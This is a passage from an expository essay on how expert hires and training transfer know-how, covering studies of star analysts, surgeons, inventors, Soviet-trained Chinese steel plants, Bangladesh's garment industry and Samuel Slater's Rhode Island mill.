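Most people in these data changed jobs for ordinary reasons, and few employers hired them to obtain a particular technology, so the averages could easily understate what an expert hired for that purpose brings. In the 2014 Danish study, managers from more productive firms raised manufacturing output by 0.055 percent. Mid-skilled recruits raised it by 0.048 percent, but there were about six times as many of them, so each manager added roughly seven times as much output as each mid-skilled recruit.

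Output one year after a hire is also a poor measure of longer projects. Texas Instruments announced its silicon transistors in May 1954, sixteen months after Teal started there, so a study of only his first year would have missed that benefit.

The averages could also be too optimistic, because they come from firms that were already producing and were usually not far behind. The gap in the 2014 study averaged about 30 percent, and the relationship may not hold for a firm that cannot make the product at all. For a given gap, recruits from the same industry had about three times the effect of recruits from other industries, which suggests that an expert in an unfamiliar technology would have more trouble applying their knowledge. The hiring firm's absorptive capacity also matters. *The impact of hiring top workers on productivity* (Lodefalk and Tang, 2018) found that firms behind the rest of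 their industry gained more from top recruits when their existing staff were better educated.

Even an accurate average for experts would be an unreliable forecast for one expert at one firm. *Human Capital in Context* (Choi and Milone, 2026) used the job histories of 101 million workers to estimate how well people and employers suit each other, judging by how long they stay together. About a quarter of the variation in fit was specific to the pairing, so it could not have been predicted from the general quality of the worker or the firm.

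## What a recruit leaves behind with the old team and employer

If performance depends heavily on how well a person and an employer suit each other, a brilliant record at one firm may be a poor guide to how the same person will perform at the next. Portability is the share of a person's performance that survives a change of employer. An engineer with five successful chip designs may have had a first-rate testing group, proprietary software and a colleague who caught most of the mistakes. A rival that hires the engineer for those designs gets none of that support. The old team's shared routines also stay behind, and because people seldom notice routines they follow every day, a recruit may not know what is missing.

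### Star analysts who changed banks

The best-known evidence on portability comes from stock analysts, who study the companies in one industry and advise investors which shares to buy. Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004), in *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, followed 1,052 star analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. Stars were analysts whom the magazine *Institutional Investor* ranked among the top four in an industry in any of those years. The magazine asks professional investors to score analysts on six criteria, including earnings forecasts, choice of shares and responsiveness, and gives larger investors' scores more weight. Fewer than 5 percent of American analysts were ranked in 1996.

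Analysts' performance fell by an average of about 20 percent after they changed banks and had not recovered five years later. Results varied a lot, and only 46 percent of the analysts did poorly in the first year. The average drop came even though analysts who move usually stay in New York, cover the same industry and serve the same clients, which should make them unusually portable. Of the people interviewed on Wall Street, 85 percent believed that an analyst's performance did not depend on the bank.

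Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, compared different kinds of move:

| Kind of move | Change in performance |
|---|---|
| To a weaker bank | Among the largest declines |
| Between equal banks | Decline for two years |
| To a stronger bank | No significant decline |
| Alone | Among the largest declines |
| With teammates | No significant decline |

The analysts' accounts suggest that those who moved lost support they had relied on at their old firms. One who left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days getting information that an assistant at Merrill would have obtained in under an hour. At the research firm Sanford C. Bernstein, a strong sales team took the analysts' recommendations to clients and reported back what the clients decided. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What It Takes to Make 'Star' Hires Pay Off* reports that analysts performed better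 when they had more high-quality colleagues, and that good salespeople also helped.

Some of the decline comes from hostility at the new employer rather than from lost support. Groysberg and colleagues describe coworkers who resented the star's pay, withheld information and refused to cooperate. A recruit treated this way does worse even with all their know-how intact, and one who arrives with a few friends is less exposed to such treatment.

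### Whether the stars were already at their peak

An analyst reaches the top of a ranking partly through luck, which doesn't last. Suppose an analyst who normally scores 100 has a lucky year at 125, accepts a rival's offer and scores 100 again the next year. That 20 percent drop would have happened at the old bank too. According to Groysberg and colleagues, shareholders seem to assume that most stars leave near their peak, and the hiring bank's share price fell by 0.74 percent on average when it announced a star's arrival. The ranking adds to the problem because someone in first place can only stay there or drop.

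Comparing movers with stars who stayed partly accounts for luck, since the stayers' good luck should also fade. Analysts who moved between equal banks performed worse for two years, and from the third year did as well as those who had not moved. The end of a lucky run would return them to their ordinary level, but it would not explain a drop below that level followed by a recovery. It should also have lowered the performance of analysts who moved to stronger banks or took their teammates along, yet neither group showed a significant decline.

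The objection is harder to dismiss for analysts who moved to weaker banks. A leading bank presumably tries hard to keep people who are still improving, so those who leave it for a smaller one may include many it was content to lose. Similarly, a new employer may agree to hire a whole team only when the analyst leading it is exceptional. Only 18 percent of the moves were from a smaller bank to one of the six biggest, so a modest decline in that small group could easily go undetected.

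The five-year figure may also partly reflect later moves, because about 36 percent of the analysts left the new bank within three years and another 29 percent left in the two years after that. The two-year dip after a move between equals is probably the cleanest estimate of how much changing employers by itself lowers performance.

### Surgeons who work at several hospitals

Studying people who work for two organisations at once avoids the question of when they chose to move. Huckman and Pisano (2003) studied heart surgeons in Pennsylvania in *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*. About 30 percent of the surgeons operated at more than one hospital in a typical quarter, while the nurses, technicians and most of the rest of the team belonged to one hospital. The data cover more than 38,000 bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals in 1994 and 1995.

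Because the same surgeon works at both hospitals during the same few months, age, training and general experience can't explain a difference in results. Huckman and Pisano give an extreme case, a surgeon whose patients died at a rate of 0.7 percent at one hospital and 6.8 percent at another. Adjusting for how ill the patients were lowered the second rate to 3.6 percent, still five times the first.

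The main test asks whether recent practice helps everywhere or only where the surgeon got it. In simplified form:

log odds of death = b × cases here + c × cases elsewhere + patient's condition + controls + error

"Cases here" is the number of bypass operations the surgeon performed at this hospital in the previous quarter, and "cases elsewhere" is the number at other hospitals. If skill were fully portable, their coefficients, b and c, would be equal. An increase of one standard deviation in operations at the same hospital, about 18 more, went with a fall of 0.34 percentage points in a typical patient's risk of dying, from a base of 1.8 percent. A one-standard-deviation increase in operations elsewhere went with a fall of 0.01 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

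This result concerns only the benefit of recent practice, which did not carry over between hospitals. A good surgeon was still good at a second hospital. The estimate of how much practice elsewhere helps is also imprecise.

The reason is also uncertain. Surgeons who bring a hospital many patients may get its best nurses and anaesthetists. When Huckman and Pisano controlled for this using the surgeon's share of the hospital's operations, the benefit of practising at that hospital fell to 0.26 points. The benefit was still statistically significant, but the difference between it and the benefit of practising elsewhere was no longer significant by the usual standards. Surgeons may also take more patients to hospitals whose teams suited them from the start, in which case familiarity would be a result of good performance as well as a cause.

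Chen (2021), in *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance*, handles that last problem better. Chen used records from Medicare, the American public insurance programme for the elderly, on bypass operations and on a procedure that widens a blocked artery with a small balloon. One doctor performs the procedure and others look after the patient before and after it, and Chen counted how often these doctors had worked together. Hospitals set rosters weeks ahead and heart attacks are unplanned, so for emergency patients it is largely chance whether the doctors on duty know each other well.

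One standard deviation more shared experience between doctors cut deaths within 30 days by 10 percent for the balloon procedure and 14 percent for bypass surgery. The results changed little after allowing for some pairs being naturally better matched, so the doctors seem to have learned to work together. Pairs with more shared experience also used fewer medical resources, which rules out more intensive treatment as the explanation.

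Personal experience was a weak substitute for familiarity with colleagues. For the balloon procedure, a doctor would need about four standard deviations more experience than average before that familiarity stopped mattering. A veteran who joins a new hospital therefore loses a benefit that even a very long career does not replace.

### Inventors who lose their teammates

Inventors are closer to the engineers whom technology companies recruit. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, studied American inventors who had a co-inventor die young. Eight years after the death, the survivors' patent output, weighted by citations, was 15 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, and their earnings were 4 percent lower. Close-knit teams accounted for the effect. They ruled out disruption at the firm as a main cause, so losing a teammate did harm even when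 the survivor had no new employer to get used to.

*Teams and Bankruptcy* (Baghai, Silva and Ye, 2024) uses data from 1980 to 2015 on American inventors whose employers went bankrupt. In the year of the bankruptcy and the year after, an inventor's chance of still working with at least three-quarters of the team from four years earlier fell by about 20 percentage points. Patenting then fell 6 percent more among inventors who had shared all their patents with colleagues at the firm than among those who had shared none, and citations per patent fell 10 percent more. The inventors who had shared none had no significant decline.

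Bankruptcy is a better test of the idea that people move at their peak, because inventors do not choose when their employer fails. Before the bankruptcy, the output of team-reliant inventors moved in parallel with that of other inventors. The extra fall in patenting also appeared among the most prolific tenth of inventors, so it was probably not just a matter of weak inventors losing the strong colleagues they had relied on.

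The losses of team-reliant inventors depended heavily on what happened to the firm. They lost nothing extra when another industrial company bought it, but their losses were roughly double the average when it was liquidated. Moving to a new employer together also reduced the losses. In states that enforce non-compete clauses, team inventors were less likely to end up together, and their output fell further. Most of the loss faded after about five years, but the figures leave out people who stopped patenting altogether, which team-reliant inventors were more likely to do.

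These studies measure how well the recruit performs. *Leaky mess or safety vaults?* (2026) instead examines whether the new employer uses what the recruit's old team knew, and compares different pieces of knowledge within the same move. For example, an inventor may have worked on one patent with a single colleague and on another with seven. The inventor, the old firm and the new firm are the same for both patents, and only the team size differs. New firms were significantly less likely to use the knowledge from larger teams.

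The proposed explanation is that larger teams divide knowledge into smaller pieces. Each member knows one part of the task thoroughly and has only a general understanding of the rest, which is of little use without the missing parts. The protection weakened when co-inventors moved together, as this explanation predicts. It also weakened when the knowledge was complex. This is harder to explain, but perhaps complex work forces team members to learn more of each other's parts. Another possible reason for the protection is that large teams work on large projects, which a new employer is less likely to be pursuing.

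### Hiring one expert or a group

If part of a team's ability lies in how its members work with each other, hiring several of them should bring more than the sum of what each would bring alone. A simple count shows why. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a team of six has 15. A rival that hires some of the six gets:

| People hired | Share of the team | Share of the pairs |
|---|---|---|
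| 1 | 17% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 20% |
| 4 | 67% | 40% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

Some pairs matter far more than others, so an employer who knows which two people depend on each other can do much better than the table implies. Still, when team members depend on each other's work, the second and third recruits may be worth more than the first, which is the reverse of Parrotta and Pozzoli's weighting.

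Employers seem to recognise the value of hiring colleagues together. *Hiring Molecules, Not Atoms* found that Danish workers who changed jobs together earned 5.5 percent more than those who moved independently. The premium was larger when their skills were related but not identical, as we would expect if employers are paying for people who complement each other.

Even a group that moves together leaves behind its old employer's resources. When the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in 1990, the head of its equity business took 70 colleagues to County NatWest Securities, the American arm of a British bank. Most of the stars left within two years because, as Groysberg and colleagues put it, they "could not rebuild their franchises". The group had kept its working relationships, but County NatWest could not replace the resources of the old bank. A government that recruits an entire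 engineering team, as the United States did with Germany's rocket engineers, would face the same limit if it could not also provide factories and materials.

A lone expert can build new working relationships, so much of the advantage of hiring a group is the time it saves. After about two years, the bankrupt firms' inventors were in new teams as stable as their old ones, but they took about five years to regain their output. An employer in no hurry could reasonably hire one person and wait, though the patent evidence suggests that person may stay indispensable for years.

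### Whether analysts and surgeons resemble engineers

There are good reasons to think the analysts' 20 percent overstates what an engineer would lose. Clients vote for analysts, so an analyst with a weaker sales team can lose votes even if the research is as good as before, whereas whether a transistor works doesn't depend on who sells it. Surgical teams have to coordinate within minutes, often with few words, while engineers can usually stop and ask. On the other hand, an engineer may depend on specialised machines and suppliers more than an analyst does.

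Direct comparisons suggest that the employer matters less for inventors than for people in finance. In a study of 2,086 mutual fund managers that Groysberg and colleagues cite, the institution accounted for 70 percent of a fund's performance and the manager for 30 percent. Bhaskarabhatla, Cabral and colleagues (2021), in *Are Inventors or Firms the Engines of Innovation?*, studied 37 years of American patents and found that inventors' own abilities were five to ten times as important as firms' capabilities in explaining why some inventors produce more than others. This is compatible with the evidence on teams, because an outstanding inventor who loses 6 percent of their output along with their colleagues is still outstanding, and because a few close colleagues are not the same as a firm's capabilities.

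The new team matters as well. *Cascading innovation*, which covers 63,976 moves between firms by engineers and scientists, found that recruits and their new teammates both did better when the team itself was diverse, and worse when diversity across the firm's teams was high.

An employer hiring for know-how may not need the recruit to perform as well as before. If a company hires an engineer to find out why its process keeps failing, the hire could succeed even if the engineer's own output halved. Portability studies don't measure this benefit because they track the recruit's results, not the employer's.

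For an engineer moving between established firms, the studies of inventors are a better starting point than those of analysts or surgeons, and they suggest a fairly modest loss. But an engineer who leaves an industry leader for a company just entering the field is more like the analyst who left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank, one of the kinds of move that led to the largest losses among analysts.

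## What training by experts adds to machines and blueprints

A company entering a new field can often buy the same machines as the industry's leaders, with drawings and manuals included, so it has little reason to recruit experts unless they add something more. Machines and documents are sometimes not enough, as when Libya bought uranium-enrichment equipment that mostly sat unused, but one failure can't show how much the missing expertise was worth. The best evidence comes from China, where a political quarrel left some steel plants with new machines and expert training, and others with only the machines.

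### Soviet help for Chinese steel

In the 1950s the Soviet Union helped China build copies of entire Soviet factories. The programme was called the 156 Projects, although the final number was 139. It cost the equivalent of about 45 percent of China's 1949 GDP. Giorcelli and Li (2026), in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, followed its 304 steel plants until 2000.

Each plant was due to receive modern machinery and blueprints, and then Soviet experts who would stay for three years on average. The experts taught engineers mathematics, physics and chemistry, and lectured them on organisation and planning. Supervisors learned statistics, quality control and how to manage workers, and technicians learned to operate the new machines.

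Much of this help came late or not at all. In the appendix to their working paper, first issued in 2021, Giorcelli and Li count 115 fires, floods and train derailments that destroyed equipment meant for China. Of 109 planned trips by experts, 87 percent started late, sometimes because the translators needed longer to learn Chinese. Meanwhile, the plants ran on old Chinese equipment. Then the alliance broke down, and in July 1960 the Soviet Union suddenly withdrew its experts and stopped deliveries. By then, 98 of the steel plants had received both machines and training, 91 had received only machines, and 115 had received neither.

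Plants at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were all meant to copy the same blast-furnace plant in Volgograd. Furnaces reached Baotou and Tangshan, but a fire destroyed the one for Taiyuan. The experts trained workers at Baotou but had to go home before they got to Tangshan. Gardner Clark, an economist who studied the steel industry, visited in the early 1960s. He found Baotou making high-quality steel under systematic quality control. Tangshan had the same modern equipment, but its workers were copying Soviet designs "without thinking" and scrapping enormous amounts of steel. Taiyuan was still using its old equipment. Tangshan's workers evidently had designs to copy, so a lack of drawings was not their main problem.

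### How much the training added

Giorcelli and Li compared the 304 plants by difference-in-differences, with a separate estimate for each year after the transfer. In simplified form:

log output = plant baseline + year effect + β(t) × machines + γ(t) × training + error

Here t is the number of years since the plant received its Soviet help, or should have received it. "Machines" and "training" each equal 1 if the plant got them and 0 if not. So β is the advantage of having the machines over having no Soviet help, and γ is the further advantage of training for a plant that already had the machines. Because output is in logarithms, a γ of 0.397 means that trained plants produced e^0.397 − 1, or 48.7 percent, more. The yearly estimates convert to these differences in output:

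| Years after the transfer | Machines alone, compared with no Soviet help | Machines and training, compared with machines alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0% (not significant) | 7.9% |
| 7 | 12.0% | 8.1% |
| 10 | 11.1% | 9.9% |
| 20 | 6.2% (not significant) | 19.1% |
| 30 | 1.4% (not significant) | 34.3% |
| 40 | 0.6% (not significant) | 48.7% |

Machines alone made little difference at first, probably because workers had trouble operating them. Their benefit peaked after seven years and then faded, while the benefit of training kept growing. After 40 years, productivity at trained plants had risen 46.4 percent relative to machine-only plants. This was almost as large as the gain in output, which did not come from using more workers, coke or iron.

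After ten years, plants that received both machines and expert training produced about 22 percent more than plants that received neither, and about half of that lead came from the machines. After 40 years, the lead was about 50 percent, and nearly all of it came from the training.

No plant received training without machines, so these figures don't measure the value of training alone. Its value might have been small, since many of the experts had learned to operate one particular type of equipment and would have had less to teach in a plant without it.

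Across all 139 projects, not just those in steel, firms that received training as well as machines had 41.5 percent higher value added in 1985 than firms that received only machines.

### Why the gap kept growing

Some of what the experts taught was quite simple. They introduced a routine for sampling molten iron that cut the time needed to determine its chemical composition from 50 minutes to two. Workers could then correct a bad batch while making it instead of discovering the problem afterwards. Twenty years after the transfer, trained plants scrapped about 16 percent less steel than machine-only plants, and customers rejected less of the steel they delivered. The experts also taught engineers to service machines before they failed, which reduced breakdowns.

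A good manual could have described much of this, and the experts shared technical data and product designs as well as teaching. The comparison therefore measures what a plant gained from having experts there for three years, including any documents they brought and any habits they managed to enforce. It does not separate tacit from codified knowledge.

The Soviet machines were among the best in the world in the 1950s but obsolete by the late 1960s. Steelmakers elsewhere were switching to the basic oxygen process, which blows oxygen through molten iron to remove carbon, and to continuous casting, which turns molten steel directly into slabs and bars instead of pouring it into separate moulds. China was largely cut off from foreign suppliers, so its plants had to develop such methods themselves. After 20 years, trained plants were 65 percentage points more likely than machine-only plants to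 use the oxygen process and 78 points more likely to use continuous casting. Machine-only plants were no more likely to use either method than plants that had received nothing.

The experts had gone home years before most of these upgrades, so they must have passed on some ability to improve a plant as well as to run one. The training had encouraged plants to set up research laboratories, and trained plants later opened their own technical schools. Profits probably helped too, because plants could keep a small share to spend on equipment. An early lead could therefore pay for later improvements, and part of the 48.7 percent may have accumulated this way.

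After China began opening to foreign trade in 1978, machine-only plants fell further behind the trained plants, even though they could now buy Western equipment. Trained plants were quicker to buy foreign equipment that complemented what they already had, and they exported about a third more steel to the West. Cohen and Levinthal's idea of absorptive capacity would predict this, since plants that already understood their own equipment were better able to use foreign equipment.

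The benefits also reached plants that the Soviet experts were never meant to visit. The steel clusters included 684 other plants that supplied the steel plants or used their products. Those linked to machine-only steel plants produced 10 percent more than those linked to steel plants without Soviet help, but they were no more productive. Plants linked to trained steel plants produced another 20.3 percent more and were 19.2 percent more productive. Giorcelli and Li attribute this to the courses that trained plants ran for engineers from related plants, though better steel would also have helped some of them. However, they cite work by Heblich and colleagues showing that counties with Soviet-backed projects had lost their advantage over similar counties by 2010, because they had specialised too narrowly.

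### Whether the plants were really comparable

These estimates all assume that, without Soviet help, output at the three groups of plants would have followed the same trend. That would be false if officials had sent the experts to the most promising plants, but there is little sign that they did. The groups had similar output, staff and planned deliveries before the transfer, and their output had moved in parallel for the previous five years. Officials also had little choice, because each plant copied a particular Soviet one, and equipment built for one project was hard to use in another. When Giorcelli and Li used only the accidents and travel delays to predict which plants received help, training still added 18.4 percent to output after 20 years and 47.3 percent after 40.

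Government favouritism towards the trained plants after 1960, or other influences over the next four decades, could also have contributed to the gap. Giorcelli and Li found no differences in the plants' supplies of raw materials, government loans, exposure to famine or turnover of local officials. Moving Soviet-trained workers to weaker plants would have narrowed the gap. The effect of when the machines arrived is harder to rule out. Experts generally came after the machines, so plants that got their machines early were more likely to finish their training before the split. They would also have had longer to obtain Soviet spare parts. That could explain some of the gap in the 1960s, but it could hardly explain why the gap was still growing in the 1990s.

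Managers in a planned economy have reasons to exaggerate, so the data warrant some caution. Giorcelli and Li checked the annual reports of 98 plants against internal records of daily operations and found no discrepancy larger than 1 percent. However, their published table lists average output before the transfer as about 602 million tons of steel per plant, more than the whole world then produced in a year. If this is only a mislabelled unit, the percentage differences are unaffected.

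China's planned economy may also partly explain the size of the gap, because a plant that received only machines could not use higher pay to hire engineers away from a plant that also received training. Where workers can change jobs freely, know-how should spread faster, and the benefits of training may go to an employer that didn't pay for it.

### Desh and Daewoo

In 1979 the South Korean company Daewoo wanted to get around American and European quotas on clothing imports, which did not yet restrict Bangladesh. It formed a partnership with Desh, a new Bangladeshi firm; the country's existing producers made saris and other clothes for the local market (Díaz de Astarloa, Eaton and colleagues, 2012, *Born-to-Export Firms*). Desh sent 130 new employees to Daewoo's factory in South Korea for eight months to study sewing, factory management and international marketing (Mottaleb and Sonobe, 2011,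 *An Inquiry into the Rapid Growth of the Garment Industry in Bangladesh*). The radio station KALW (2013) interviewed a Korean who had worked alongside them and flew to Bangladesh in 1980 to help set up the Desh factory.

Within a few years, almost all of the trainees had left Desh. Some opened their own factories and others managed existing ones. Many became traders and found foreign buyers for new manufacturers that did not yet know how to export. Bangladesh's garment exports grew from $1.8 million in 1980 to $47 billion in 2023, according to the Economics Observatory. An economist who compared Desh with a firm that had trained nobody would have missed most of the benefit, because the trainees were using their skills elsewhere.

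Mostafa and Klepper (2018), in *Industrial Development Through Tacit Knowledge Seeding*, studied two episodes in the industry's history and concluded that know-how from abroad was essential to both its start and its later expansion. Experienced workers carried this know-how to new firms, although the pioneering firm had not intended them to. Rhee and Belot (1990), in *Export Catalysts in Low-Income Countries*, report that departing staff also spread know-how in Indonesian plywood and Colombian flowers. However, they chose their eleven cases because the exports had succeeded, so the cases cannot show how often foreign training fails.

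The training accounts for only part of the $47 billion. Bangladesh had low wages and, until 1986, no quotas. From 1982 the government let garment makers import machinery duty-free, and other East Asian companies followed Daewoo and trained workers of their own. Mottaleb and Sonobe agree that the Daewoo course started the industry but argue that one transfer of knowledge cannot explain three decades of growth. They surveyed 92 knitwear manufacturers and found that firms with better-educated owners grew faster, and they think these owners kept learning from abroad. Educated and wealthy Bangladeshis had shown no interest in making clothes until they saw Desh succeed. Much of Desh's influence may therefore have come from proving that the business was profitable. Desh needed the training to do this, but others could learn from its success without meeting a single trainee.

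### Willing teachers and poached experts

A firm that poaches an expert should not expect results like those in China. The Soviet experts could hand over designs openly, but a poached engineer who did that might be sued. The Soviet experts also taught whole workforces next to the machines, and Daewoo taught 130 people together in a working factory. Daewoo also had a financial reason to teach well. Zia Archive's *The Garments Takeoff* (2022) describes the cost of the course as a loan that Desh was to repay with a percentage of its exports.

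A recruit can have an incentive not to train others, since an expert whom nobody else can replace has more bargaining power. The Soviet experts, by contrast, planned to leave after about three years, so their pupils had to learn to manage without them.

But a willing teacher can also stop teaching, as the Soviet Union did in 1960, or leave things out. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, visited one of the Soviet-backed steelworks and found Chinese experts running the entire process. He complained that the British and Americans never let Indians manage the most important parts of their plants in India. Daewoo was generous partly because quotas limited what it could export from Korea. Companies seldom teach rivals who could take their customers, so a newcomer that wants such knowledge may have to hire someone who has it.

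The spread of know-how from Desh to its competitors looks more like poaching than teaching, because Desh did not choose to share it. People with eight months of training and a few years of experience evidently knew enough to start or run a garment factory. Garments were an easy product to start with because anyone with the money could import sewing machines, whereas an engineer leaving a steelworks would have needed a blast furnace.

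## Rebuilding machines from memory: Samuel Slater and the British emigration bans

Unlike Bangladesh's garment makers, who could buy their sewing machines, American cotton spinners in the 1780s had no legal way to buy the best spinning machines, because Britain made them and banned their export. Britain also made it a crime to recruit people who understood the machines. In 1789 Samuel Slater, a 21-year-old Englishman who had just finished his apprenticeship, emigrated to the United States without any drawings. Fifteen months later he had a British-style spinning mill running in Rhode Island.

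### What Slater had to reproduce

To make cotton yarn, a spinner straightens the fibres, draws them out into a thin strand, twists the strand for strength and winds it up. On the spinning jenny, a hand-operated machine with many spindles, the operator drew out and twisted a length of yarn, then stopped to wind it on. Richard Arkwright's water frame of 1769 drew, twisted and wound the yarn at the same time. Jeremy (1973), in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, explains that this was faster and particularly suited coarse and medium yarns. The water frame also made cotton yarn strong enough for the warp, the lengthwise threads of a cloth.

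The drawing out depended on pairs of rollers, each turning faster than the pair before:

draft = surface speed of the last rollers / surface speed of the first rollers

Arkwright's frame had four pairs of rollers. If the last pair turned six times as fast as the first, a foot of cotton came out six feet long and a sixth as thick. A rotating arm called a flyer then twisted the yarn while winding it onto a bobbin.

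The frame was the last in a series of machines. A carding machine first pulled the raw cotton across leather studded with small iron teeth, which laid the fibres side by side. Another machine then stretched the fleece and twisted it lightly. Bad carding spoiled every later step, so a builder had to get the spacing of the teeth right as well as the speeds of the rollers.

### The bans and their enforcement

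Parliament passed ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 to keep skilled workers and machinery at home. An act of 1749 made it a crime to entice workers in any British or Irish manufacturing industry to emigrate, and acts of 1774 and 1781 restricted exports of textile equipment. Under an Irish act of 1785, anyone who enticed a textile worker abroad faced a £500 fine and a year in prison.

American Heritage's *Father Of Our Factory System* describes British agents and the Royal Navy intercepting almost every smuggled machine. Using records from the Board of Trade, which coordinated much of the enforcement, Jeremy (1977) found in *Damming the Flood* that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce. Parliament exempted some hand carding tools to protect their makers' jobs. Emigrants could also lie. When a cutler named Samuel Mearbeck reached Boston with his tools, customs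 officers asked whether he had sworn a false oath to get out of England. The officers laughed at his reply, a line of satirical verse blaming whoever had imposed the oath, and wrote it down.

Witnesses told a parliamentary committee in 1824 that French manufacturers or their agents had visited English workshops and hired workers away with high wages. Some of these workers later returned to England to obtain newer machines and recruit more people. Parliament repealed many of the restrictions in 1824 and 1825 but kept controls on machinery exports until 1843.

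The bans probably did more to stop machines than people, because customs officers could search a crate but couldn't tell what a passenger knew. They also gave emigrants a strong reason to leave drawings and models behind. Many British mill owners guarded their mills with high walls and a gatehouse, so a former employee was often the best source of information about what went on inside.

### American attempts before Slater

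Simple machines crossed the Atlantic quite easily. Joseph Hague sailed from Liverpool in May 1774 and had built a spinning jenny in Philadelphia by 1775. A Philadelphia magazine published the design of another jenny in April 1775, and Jeremy judges it close to the most sophisticated jennies in nineteenth-century England.

More complicated machines were harder to assemble. In 1783 a spinning mule, which combined features of the jenny and the water frame, arrived in Philadelphia from England. Hague tried and failed to assemble it. Samuel Crompton had invented the mule in 1779, five years after Hague left, so Hague had probably never seen one working. Jeremy concludes that a new technology at first needed an "informed mechanic" as well as the hardware.

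William Pollard, also in Philadelphia, knew Arkwright's design and two later British improvements to it. But the frame he tried to patent in 1790 appears to have had two pairs of rollers instead of four, which would have seriously limited how far it could draw out the cotton.

Hiring immigrants did not help an employer who could not judge their skills. Cole (1928), in *Industrial and Commercial Correspondence of Alexander Hamilton Anticipating His Report on Manufactures*, quotes George Cabot, who was involved in a cotton mill at Beverly, Massachusetts. The mill hired several Europeans, mostly Irish, but none had mastered any branch of the business and only one stayed. Cabot complained that people as ignorant as the mill's owners could be misled by "every pretender to knowledge". Cohen and Levinthal's idea of lockout would predict this difficulty. Cabot also found that unskilled workers needed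 the best cotton, because they would waste anything worse.

Money was not enough either. In 1791 Alexander Hamilton, the Treasury secretary, backed a large manufacturing company in New Jersey and gave William Pearce, an immigrant, money towards machines for a cotton mill. According to Garmon, the company failed because its founders did not adapt British factory methods to a mostly agricultural population.

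### From Derbyshire to Pawtucket

Moses Brown, a rich retired merchant in Providence, Rhode Island, had similar trouble. In April 1789 he leased a shed beside the falls at nearby Pawtucket and stocked it with spinning machines, some bought and some newly made. According to the Rhode Island Historical Society's *Almy & Brown Records*, none worked well enough to be profitable. Brown later wrote that two Scots' machinery had failed because they "took their Ideas from Observation and not from Experience". In September 1789 he reorganised the business as Almy & Brown, under his future son-in-law William Almy and his cousin Smith Brown, and kept looking for a skilled workman.

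Slater had the experience the two Scots lacked. At fourteen he had gone to work for Jedediah Strutt, Arkwright's business partner, and in 1783 he signed on as Strutt's apprentice until age 21. Mill owners then had to build their own machines, so Slater learned to make them as well as run them. He also supervised one of Strutt's mills and helped oversee the construction of another cotton works.

Slater decided to emigrate because of a newspaper report that Pennsylvania had paid £100 to the maker of a textile machine. He told his mother he was going to London, and on 13 September 1789 he boarded a ship as a farm labourer, according to American Heritage. He reached New York on 18 November and took a job at a textile company with poor machines. Two weeks later he wrote to Brown, claiming "upwards of eight years" of experience, although he had started with Strutt only about seven years earlier.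 But he had brought his apprenticeship contract, hidden from British customs, which gave Brown a way to check an applicant that Cabot apparently never had.

Slater arrived in Providence on 18 January 1790 and told Brown that the machines at Pawtucket were "good for nothing in their present condition". He agreed to build new ones, using whatever old parts he could, if Brown supplied a mechanic who was legally bound not to reveal or copy the work.

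Slater needed several craftsmen to rebuild the machines. As he drew the parts in chalk, Sylvanus Brown, a local woodworker, cut them out of oak. Sylvanus Brown had already built water-powered mills and visited mill sites in Europe, according to the Historical Marker Database's *Sylvanus Brown House*. Oziel Wilkinson ran an ironworks in the village, and his son David forged the spindle shafts and rollers. Pliny Earle, from Leicester, Massachusetts, made the toothed leather for the carding machines. Moses Brown and his partners paid for the work and sold the yarn.

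In April 1790 Slater's new employers, who knew his knowledge was rare, made him a partner, with a dollar a day in wages, half-ownership of the machinery and half of the net profits. These terms were far better than those of ordinary Danish recruits, who kept at most 8 percent of the gains they brought.

Slater nearly failed to get the carding machine working. In its first trial the cotton piled up on the teeth. He worked out that the teeth were too far apart and were bending back under pressure, and he and Earle beat them into shape with a piece of old grindstone. The mill made its first yarn with the complete water-powered system on 20 December 1790.

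### Whether Slater worked "strictly from memory"

*The Making of a Hero* (Conrad, 1986) disputes the legend that Slater built the machines "strictly from memory" and without significant help. The claim that he had no significant help is plainly false. Slater designed and directed the work, but he relied on skilled woodworkers and metalworkers, and on Moses Brown for money, a building and water power.

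It is less clear whether Slater worked from memory. He probably arrived without drawings, but he could look at the machines Brown had already bought. The Rhode Island Historical Society notes that sources differ on whether he altered these or replaced them. Mohanty, in *Rhode Island and the Industrial Revolution*, credits local artisans with refining them. The Historical Society also says that Slater and his helpers were running water-powered machines on Arkwright's principle after only two months. If that is right, they probably reused a good deal, because building everything from scratch would have taken longer. American Heritage's account places most of the construction after April, which would have left more time for new work.

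The evidence therefore supports a smaller feat of memory than the legend claims, but Slater was still important. Brown had the shed, the river, the money and some of the machinery for nine months before Slater arrived, and he still could not make the business work. Slater knew what a good machine should do and could find out why a bad one failed. He could have written down the roller speeds, but Earle could not have worked out from them why the cotton was piling up.

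### How the know-how spread, and how far America lagged

The purpose-built mill that Brown's partners opened in July 1793 had 72 spindles, according to Belper Research's *People*. Mohanty counts 17 mills within 30 miles of Providence in 1809, and 38 with a total of 48,034 spindles in 1812. By the end of the War of 1812, Rhode Island, Massachusetts and Connecticut had 165 mills, many founded by Slater's former employees. As at Desh, workers learned the business and took their knowledge elsewhere, despite Slater's early attempt to keep his designs secret.

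Know-how accounted for only part of the growth. Trade restrictions from 1807 and then the War of 1812 kept out British goods, which made spinning cotton in America much more profitable. Brown and his partners also financed many of the region's mills.

American mills remained behind Britain's for decades. The records behind Jeremy's Philadelphia study give some idea of the delays:

| Technology | Patented in Britain | Recorded in America | Delay |
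|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning jenny | 1770 | Philadelphia, 1775 | 5 years |
| Arkwright's water frame | 1769 | Pawtucket, 1790 | 21 years |
| Device that stops a power loom when the shuttle jams | 1796 | Philadelphia, 1814 | 18 years |

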